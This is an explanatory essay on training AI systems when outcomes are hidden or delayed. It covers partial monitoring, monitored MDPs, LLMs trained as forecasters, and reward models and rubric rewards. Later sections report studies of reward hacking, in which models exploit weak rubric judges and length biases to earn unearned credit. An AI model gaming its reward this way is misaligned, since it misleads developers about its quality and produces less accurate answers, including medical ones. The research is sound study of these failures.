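A game is trivial if one action is best whatever happens. Otherwise, its class depends on whether the learner can compare *neighbouring* actions. Two actions are neighbours if a small change in how often each outcome occurs can switch the best choice from one to the other. The game is easy, or *locally observable*, if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between neighbours from the signals it gets while choosing between them. It is hard, or *globally observable* but not locally observable, if the learner has to use some other action with a higher loss to make the comparison. It is hopeless if no combination of actions reveals the difference.

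When $c$ is ¼, for example, "spam" and "don't know" are neighbours, and choosing "don't know" shows how the two compare. When $c$ is ¾, the neighbours are "spam" and "not spam", and choosing either one reveals nothing about the other.

These are worst-case results. "Hopeless" means that every learner does badly in some possible world, which may not be the real one. A filter that always answers "not spam" would do well in an office that gets little spam, although it couldn't learn from its observations that it was doing well. Real emails also don't come from an opponent trying to maximise the filter's regret. The classification therefore concerns what a learner can guarantee, and it can't show that a particular grants officer or AI model has poor judgement.

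### Which class is the grants officer in?

The officer never sees what her rejected applicants would have achieved, but this alone doesn't make her problem hopeless. Antos and colleagues describe an orchard that can either sell each apple or taste it, and that finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. The orchard loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple, and also loses 1 if it tastes a healthy one, because it can no longer sell that apple.

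The officer's problem has the same structure if she considers one application at a time. She learns whether a project was worthwhile only if she funds it, and she can err by funding a poor project or rejecting a good one. Antos and colleagues show that the apple game is easy, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

This guarantee would require the officer to sometimes fund applications that she expects to fail. The algorithm that Antos and colleagues analyse keeps the chance of a revealing action to at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% when there are 10,000 decisions. An officer who gave up on small research groups after two failures would not meet this condition.

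The guarantee is also limited, because regret compares her only with the best single rule, such as always funding or always rejecting a certain kind of application, and not with someone who picks every winner. She gets a signal after each round of the game, but if she makes 40 real decisions a year and results take five years, she will make 200 before the first result arrives. She also has to know the losses in advance, so she must already have judged how much a better test is worth compared with a cure.

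She can't learn to tell good projects from bad ones if both produce the same signals. Suppose her foundation counts only published papers, and worthless projects produce as many as valuable ones. Like the filter that gets signal A every time, she would have plenty of data but no way to learn which projects were valuable. If valuable projects produced slightly more papers, she could learn something, but very slowly.

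### When a reward exists but is hidden

Partial monitoring treats each round separately, but in many tasks an action also affects what happens next. *Monitored Markov decision processes* cover this case. They add a monitor to the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor shows the system either the true reward or nothing, and hidden rewards still count towards the goal, as with the robot that waters plants while their owners are away.

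Parisi and colleagues show why optimism fails here, using a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The system earns the value of any coin it reaches but sees that value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic system starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It goes to the near coin, sees no reward and has no reason to lower its estimate, so it keeps going back. It has no reason to push the button, which seems to bring only a penalty, or to try the far coin, which seems no better than the near one.

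If the rewards were always visible, the system would lower its estimate for the near coin after a visit and try the far one. Hidden reward is a different problem from sparse reward. Parisi and colleagues point out that the system would still choose the wrong coin even if every empty square gave it visible feedback about how far away the large coin was.

Their solution is to make the system try neglected actions even when they look bad. At step $t$, it finds the action it has tried least often and divides $\log t$by the number of tries. If the result is above a threshold, it tries that action again. With a threshold of 1, it would retry an action tried fewer than seven times at step 1,000, and fewer than fourteen times at step 1,000,000. It therefore explores less and less but never stops. They prove that the system eventually finds the best policy, provided it can see each reward under some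 circumstances.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) dropped that condition in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. If a reward is never visible, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy, so they aimed for a *minimax-optimal* one, which is best on the assumption that every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible. Suppose one door leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure, but the system can never see which. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the third door leads to the treasure.

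Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of run. In some, it looks for rewards that it hasn't yet seen, and in the others, it acts as well as it can while assuming the worst about those rewards. Assuming the worst all the time would stop it from looking, while optimism all the time would send it back to the hidden rewards for ever. With high probability, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but about

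$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of a run, and $\rho$ is the lowest chance of seeing any reward that is ever visible. If $\rho$ falls from 100% to 5%, the bound becomes twenty times as large. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, as in their experiments, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ is ten billion, so the bound is no guide to how long training will take in practice.

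In practice the algorithm was much faster. Kazemipour and colleagues tested it on 48 small tasks, and it beat Parisi and colleagues' earlier method on 43 and matched it on the other five. In one grid, the algorithm learned to reach the treasure even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by about 30%.

The permanently hidden squares in that grid had the worst possible reward, −10, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. It might not be correct in the officer's work. If she could never see the results of research into cures, she would treat that research as worthless under a minimax-optimal policy. This would protect her from the worst case, but she might never fund the most valuable projects.

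### Ways round the impossibility

Prior knowledge can make a hopeless game trivial. Suppose we know that at least 90% of the emails are not spam. The filter that can't request labels can then answer "not spam" every time and have zero regret without learning anything. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, similarly show that restricting which worlds are possible can make a game much easier. But the knowledge has to come from outside the game. If most of the office's emails become spam, the filter has no way to detect the change.

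Another option is to pay to observe outcomes that would otherwise go unseen. A foundation could follow up the applicants it rejected, since some will have found money elsewhere. The sample would still be biased, because applicants chosen by another funder may be better than the other rejected ones.

It is hard to know how much to spend on information. Kirschner and colleagues recommend a method called *information-directed sampling*, which chooses actions to minimise

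$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}.$$

The method favours options with a low ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. Suppose one option has an expected regret of 0.1 and provides 0.001 units of information, giving a ratio of 10. Another has an expected regret of 0.5 and provides 0.1 units, giving a ratio of 2.5. The method prefers the second, although its expected regret is five times as high. Choosing randomly between the two, with a 23% chance of picking the second, lowers the ratio further, to about 1.6. Kirschner and colleagues show that this approach has nearly the best possible worst-case growth in regret for every game with finitely many actions, whereas optimism doesn't work for all of them.

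Randomised choices also produce less biased data. Suppose a foundation would normally reject 200 applications, 30 of which would have succeeded. If it gives each a 10% chance of funding, it should see about three successes. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 30, which is correct on average, though a single estimate could easily be off by 16 or more. If the officer had chosen which ones to fund herself, she might have picked the most promising and got an estimate that was too high. But randomisation only helps if some of the available actions reveal something, so it can't help a filter that gets signal A every time.

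If cases share some structure, results from one can help predict results in another. Suppose established laboratories succeed with 60% of improvements to existing tests and 20% of searches for cures, and small groups succeed with 50% of improvements. The officer has never funded a small group to look for a cure. If the type of group and the type of project have separate effects that add up, she can estimate a success rate of 50 − 40, or 10%. But if small groups are unusually good at finding cures, the estimate will be too low, and she won't be able to tell from her records.

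Mohammedalamen and Bowling used their plant-watering robot to test whether a neural network could use shared structure. They first let the robot ask to see its rewards, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero kept asking throughout training. Another learned to predict rewards from those it had seen, and soon stopped asking because it no longer needed to.

Next, they showed the robot its rewards only in the left half of the room. Those rewards didn't rule out a penalty for watering plants on the right, so in theory the robot couldn't know whether it should water them. But the network predicted rewards for the right half from what it had learned on the left, and the robot watered the plants almost equally well on both sides.

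The same ability caused mistakes when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though the cacti looked different.

To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The robot then learned a policy that did well under the most pessimistic models in random samples of ten. In a room with several unfamiliar plants, the ordinary robot watered one type about four times per run on average, although this varied a lot. The cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often and watered the familiar plants slightly more. Disagreement between the models can show that a plant is unfamiliar, but not whether it needs water. If a foundation trained a model this way, it might turn down most unfamiliar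 kinds of research, including some that would have worked.

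## Can a model learn judgement by waiting for events to resolve?

Late feedback is a milder problem than missing feedback, because the outcome eventually arrives. Forecasting is the clearest test of whether a machine can learn from late feedback. A forecaster has no rule for predicting whether a government will fall by June, and nobody knows the true probability, but anyone can check in July whether it did. Human forecasters became more accurate with training and teamwork. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on forecasting questions, using real outcomes to determine the reward.

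### Rewarding honest probabilities

The reward should encourage the model to report the probability it actually believes. The Brier score, the squared error that measured accuracy in the human forecasting tournament, does this. If an event has probability $p$ and the model forecasts $q$, its average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the event. The second is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and positive otherwise. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasting 100% adds 0.09 to the average score. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if only forecasting the true probability gets the best average.

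Simpler rewards don't encourage a model to report its confidence accurately. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If the model earns 1 for predicting the right outcome and 0 for predicting the wrong one, answering "yes" earns 0.7 on average whether it states 51% or 100%, so it has no reason to state 70%. If it instead earns the probability it gave to the actual outcome, a forecast of 70% earns 0.58 on average and a forecast of 100% earns 0.70, so this reward teaches the model to exaggerate.

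The *log score*, another strictly proper score, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the log score is −4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. With a 0.1% chance, the log score falls to −6.9, while the Brier score rises only to 0.998.

### Using the past instead of waiting

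A model that had to wait for every event would learn very slowly, so researchers train on events that have already happened. They choose a date, give the model only articles published before it, and ask it about something that happened afterwards. The model states a probability, and a program compares it with the known result. Events that took months to resolve can provide rewards as fast as the model can make forecasts.

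Training on resolved events works properly only if the events happened after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date of the latest text it learned from. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model doesn't need to search or reason if it can recall the answer. An older model would have more events after its cutoff, but it would also be a weaker forecaster.

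The cutoff also limits how late the feedback can be. Suppose a model's training data ends in early 2025 and its developers train it on forecasting questions in late 2026. They can use questions that took up to a year and a half to resolve, but not a five-year forecast of a research project's results. That forecast would have to start in 2021, and the training data may already cover the project's first few years.

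### How later information leaks in

The most obvious leak is the model's own memory. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from after that date.

Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when researchers restrict the dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited search that returned an article about how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, so its presence in the results was a clue to those events.

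The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a company closed in 2024, a researcher who writes questions from 2025 news will find few articles about it and rarely ask about its 2024 results. A model might then learn that any company in a question is still in business. Questions with distant deadlines cause a similar problem. If a researcher in 2025 collects only resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", the answer to nearly all of them will be yes, because questions about events that haven't happened are mostly still open.

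The safest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that waiting for the outcomes can take months or years.

### Overconfidence and collapse

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, May 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. The researchers gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, and it forecast the result. They used each question only once, because repeating questions taught the model the answers. In later runs they added about 100,000 computer-generated questions.

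Training with ordinary GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, made the model overconfident. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event, the model gave a probability of zero. About 39% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale.

Turtel and colleagues blame the step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 90% once and 100% once. The table shows the advantage of the 100% forecast.

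| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, training favours the honest forecast because the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, but dividing makes every gain and loss the same size and so rewards forecasts of certainty.

When the researchers removed the division, extreme forecasts fell to about 8% of the total, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and produce gibberish. Some training runs collapsed. Penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations made training more stable, although a few garbled phrases remained.

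The best version used another algorithm, ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned estimate. This version combined seven forecasts per question, and the researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If events given an 80% chance happen 70% of the time, the gap is 0.10.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
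|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Training improved the forecasts, and a small model beat a much larger one, but training closed only about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Combining forecasts may explain some of the improvement. A version that was trained only on the 10,000 market questions and did not combine forecasts scored 0.199.

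### Questions without a list of answers

A yes/no question gives the forecaster the possible outcomes, which makes the problem more like one of Savage's small worlds. It also makes the reward noisy, because bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model had to think of the candidates itself, although it was still given the question.

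Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and about 52,000 questions remained after filtering. Over 40% of the questions chosen at an intermediate stage contained the answer. When the researchers trained a model without removing such leaks, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give one answer and the probability $q$ that it was right. They adapted the Brier score so that higher was better: a correct answer scored $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scored $-q^2$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, reporting $q=p$ scores $p^2$ on average. For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, that is only 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with $q=0$. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

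Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. The same honest guess then earned 0.0525 on average, and the best probability to report was still 5%. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and the model became more accurate. Rewarding only correct answers made the model's probabilities so poor that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence.

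The final model, OpenForecaster, got a better adapted Brier score on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. The test events happened after Qwen3's release in April 2025, so the model couldn't have remembered them. But news outlets report some events late, such as scientific breakthroughs, which can make those questions easier than they look.

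### Larger models and better evidence

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026) applied the method to the larger Qwen3-32B, training it on 5,120 yes/no questions using the log score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for the untrained Qwen3-235B. On 500 computer-generated questions, it improved from 0.243 to 0.198. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the gain.

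The starting scores were hardly better than answering 50% every time, which left plenty of room for improvement. The test forecasts began in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, and its developers haven't published its knowledge cutoff, so the model may already have been trained on news from those months. If it was, the further training might have taught it to rely on its memory. The researchers also work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, so they have an interest in the result.

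The models in these experiments were given articles, whereas *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) trained a model to find its own. The system, AlphaBet, uses the language model GLM-4.5-Air to search for articles, read them, run calculations and state probabilities. It does this at several dates before each event, and the outcome determines the reward for every date. The training set contained 3,965 forecasts from 1,028 events, all of which came after the model's public release.

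The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. It used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all of an event's possible outcomes, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| AlphaBet trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
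| AlphaBet trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without this training | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. This is encouraging for decisions whose results come late, although two weeks is far shorter than a research grant.

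Ye and colleagues also tested whether AlphaBet had learned to find better evidence or to make better use of it. They gave several models the articles that AlphaBet had found and those that the untrained model had found. AlphaBet's articles improved the forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's forecasts were about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Even without any articles, AlphaBet's forecasts were 0.035 better, so part of its advantage came from correcting the model's general habits.

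The betting crowd was still much more accurate than AlphaBet after training. On a geometric average, AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd did, up from about half before training.

### What outcomes can't easily teach

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) surveys this research and identifies several weaknesses in learning from outcomes. One is that an outcome doesn't show which search or step of reasoning helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. For example, Ye and colleagues found that letting AlphaBet keep a notebook between dates made its forecasts slightly worse. They suspect this was because the reward for each date gave no credit for notes that helped later.

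Training on a single outcome can also reward luck. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 90% will score well three times in ten. Xu and colleagues add that such training may encourage a model to write reasoning that justifies the known result, even if the earlier evidence didn't support it.

They also warn that some training setups may encourage models to forecast *base rates*, or how often events of that kind happen. Suppose half of the questions have a 5% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 35% chance. A model that always answers 20% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A model that can tell the two kinds apart, and answers 5% or 35% accordingly, lowers this to 0.1375. That improvement of 0.0225 is small compared with the variation between single questions, where the 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is "no" and 0.64 if it is "yes". It can therefore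 take many questions for the improvement to show up in training.

Market prices could provide a steadier reward than outcomes. Suppose a market always gives a 60% chance to events whose true chance is 70%. A single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is much further from the true chance than the market's price is. After about twenty similar events, the share that happened will typically be as close to 70% as the market's price is. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on prices when similar events are rare and more on outcomes when they are common. But a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market, and many questions have no market.

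Some of the gains may also be achievable with fewer resources. Xu and colleagues describe a separate program that adjusts a model's probabilities after it makes its forecasts. This has outperformed training the model to forecast. They want researchers to compare the two approaches using the same data and computing power. AlphaBet's advantage without any articles suggests this comparison matters.

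These difficulties are serious, but most shrink with more events. Chandak and colleagues found that another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept improving as they gave it more training questions. The spam filter, by contrast, gains nothing from another million emails because it gets no feedback on whether they were spam.

### Forecasts and decisions

A model's forecasts in these experiments don't affect what happens. The same person becomes Ukraine's prime minister whether the model gave her a 5% or 95% chance, and the model gets a score either way. But a decision can determine which outcomes anyone sees. A model that forecasts 1,000 events gets 1,000 results, while one that chooses 100 of 1,000 grant applications to fund gets at most 100. Training it on projects that other foundations funded would provide some of the missing outcomes, but not those for projects that everybody turned down.

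More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a search for a cure is worth funding if its chance of success is above 10%, and the true chance is 12%. A grant officer who forecasts 9% will reject it, and one who forecasts 40% will fund it. The first forecast has the better expected Brier score but leads to the wrong decision. The threshold also depends on how much the cure is worth, which a model doesn't learn from the forecasting reward.

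Financial markets provide some evidence of this gap. Xu and colleagues point out that traders with identical probabilities can get different returns if they bet different amounts. They also cite the M6 forecasting competition, which showed a gap between forecasting and investment performance, and PolyBench, a simulation in which many of the AI systems tested lost money.

The 2025 model did better in its own simulation. It made a profit of $52 on bets that cost $433, and almost all of the profit came from questions where the market's price was between 40% and 60%. The simulation tested decisions, but it was easy in an important respect, because a bettor finds out what happened even if she doesn't bet.

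A forecast can also affect events as a decision does, because people may act on it once it is published. If depositors trust a model that predicts their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The model would then get a good score for predicting an event it had helped cause, much like the doctor who spread typhoid.

### Ventures without a precedent

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, doubt that AI will replace human decision-making under uncertainty, because they think AI predicts from data while people can reason from theories about causes. A person can therefore believe something that the existing data don't support. They call this mismatch a *data–belief asymmetry*, and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900, a forecaster with a complete record of attempts at powered flight would have found only failures. Someone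 with a theory of how wings produce lift could work out why the earlier machines had failed and what to try next. Felin and Holweg argue that theories let people run experiments that generate new data. If they are right, the record of failed cures may be a poor guide to whether a new idea for a cure will work.

A new idea may still be predictable because it can have a lot in common with old ones. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted which of two AI research ideas would perform better on standard tests. Existing systems did no better than chance. A model trained on 7,000 pairs of ideas chose correctly in 77% of 1,500 new pairs from after its knowledge cutoff. This is good evidence that novelty alone doesn't make forecasting impossible. It is weaker evidence that models could forecast flight or a cure, because researchers had already tried both ideas in each pair and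 had an agreed way to measure the results.

A low forecast also needn't stop anyone from trying. A 2% chance of powered flight could have been well worth the cost of a workshop and some gliders. But plenty of people have had theories that went against the data and turned out to be wrong, so we can't infer from the success of flight how often such beliefs deserve funding.

Felin and Holweg's point about experiments is harder to answer with the existing evidence. AlphaBet learned to look for information, but only in articles already written. The grants officer could pay for a small pilot study to find out whether a cure was plausible before funding the whole project. None of these four experiments trained a model to make that kind of choice.

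## Can human verdicts and written criteria replace the missing outcome?

A foundation that can't wait ten years for the results of its grants can ask its officers what they think of each application. Developers of AI models do something similar when no program can check an answer. They use people's opinions as the reward, either by training a model to predict which answers people prefer or by writing down what a good answer should contain. Both methods provide plenty of quick feedback, but it is based on people's verdicts rather than actual outcomes.

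### A reward model trained on choices

A *reward model* predicts how much people would like an answer. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. They then train the model to give each answer a score $r$, usually on the assumption that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training widens the gap between the scores if the person chose A and narrows it if she chose B. After many thousands of choices, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. A language model then writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

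The scores reflect whatever led people to choose as they did. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object that a reward model compresses many considerations into one number that nobody can inspect. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. If the better answers in the training pairs were usually longer, a language model could raise its reward by padding its answers.

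### A rubric with weights

Developers can instead state their criteria openly in a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational testing, where they turn a general sense of quality into separate criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. In AI training, the marker is usually another language model, which developers call a *judge* or *verifier*. The reward is

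$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table shortens the seven criteria and uses the training weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Of the two invented answers, A recommends the full 780 and B recommends 150 without showing a calculation.

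| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the blood results call for caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
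| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.7/5.3 = 0.32** | **2.9/5.3 = 0.55** |

Training would favour answer B, the safer one, but this result depends on careful marking. If a judge saw the calculation in answer A but overlooked that the answer did not give a reduced dose, answer A's reward would rise to 2.4/5.3, or 0.45.

### What rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions and separately on about 20,000 science questions. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating out of ten, instead of adding up the criteria's weights.

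Compared with training on a judge's ratings out of ten without a rubric, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The improvement over a stronger baseline, in which the judge had no rubric but could see the reference answer, was small.

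Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. They trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating out of ten | 23.9% |
| Rating out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
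| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by twelve. Rubrics helped, but much of the benefit came from someone already knowing a good answer. The grants officer has no reference answer for whether the cure exists.

Rubrics written for each question did better than a single list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. But in another test, removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models writing the rubrics were bad at predicting which mistakes the answers would contain.

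### A judge that gives too much credit

If a rubric is a proxy for quality, a model might learn to raise its score without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by marking the same answers twice against the same rubrics. One judge provided the reward during training. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also marked the answers, but its marks were not used in training.

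The experiment used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge's matched on 92% of both. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel considered most of the model's newly earned credit wrong. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

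The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes were similar. In about 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, as with the missing reduced dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

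A better judge therefore removes much of the problem, though it is more expensive to run. Developers who can't afford one might still be able to stop training before the panel's scores fall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this probability correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked at nearly the same point in training. The weak judge's scores kept rising to the end, so they couldn't show when to stop.

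### A rubric that leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can only score what is in the rubric. An answer to the bicarbonate question could recommend a second drug that would kill the patient and still receive the full reward, as long as it met all seven criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by asking the panel to compare the model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. With the medical rubrics in front of them, the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

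| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by containing a fact, a warning or some formatting, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. After training, answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

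This evidence is limited because the panel consisted of language models, which may share a dislike of long answers, and because the researchers did not retrain with a better-balanced rubric to confirm the cause. The panel's tastes are less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness. The result also makes HealthBench scores harder to interpret, because 76% of the benchmark's weight is on things an answer should contain. HealthBench scores kept rising during training with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when marking without a rubric. The same effect could explain some of Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench, but not their gains on multiple-choice questions.

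A foundation would have similar trouble with a rubric for grading a model's assessments of applications. The foundation could easily check whether each assessment discusses the budget, the team and the risks, but the model could learn to discuss all three at length and still recommend the wrong project.

### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly removing 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest. A model that has found a shortcut for satisfying "well organised" earns nothing for it whenever that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to score well. Within a step, they scored all attempts at a question on the same criteria so that the rewards were comparable.

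Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark answers to new questions. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

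| Test | Criteria removed | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across three model sizes, dropout improved scores late in training by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 points on ResearchQA. But it only slowed the decline, and barely changed the best scores. On ResearchQA, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when scores have peaked. It also can't reward a quality missing from the rubric, and the experiment didn't test for such qualities because both judges marked against written criteria.

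Jia and colleagues' method is better suited to catching what a fixed rubric omits. Their judge reads two answers, notes how they differ and writes new criteria for that pair. It then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If one answer explained the dose slightly better but recommended a lethal second drug, the judge could add a criterion about that drug even if no fixed rubric mentioned it. Jia and colleagues report better agreement with known preferences on four standard tests, and steady gains when they used the method for training. The method still relies on the judge to recognise that the drug is lethal.

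### Citations as verdicts

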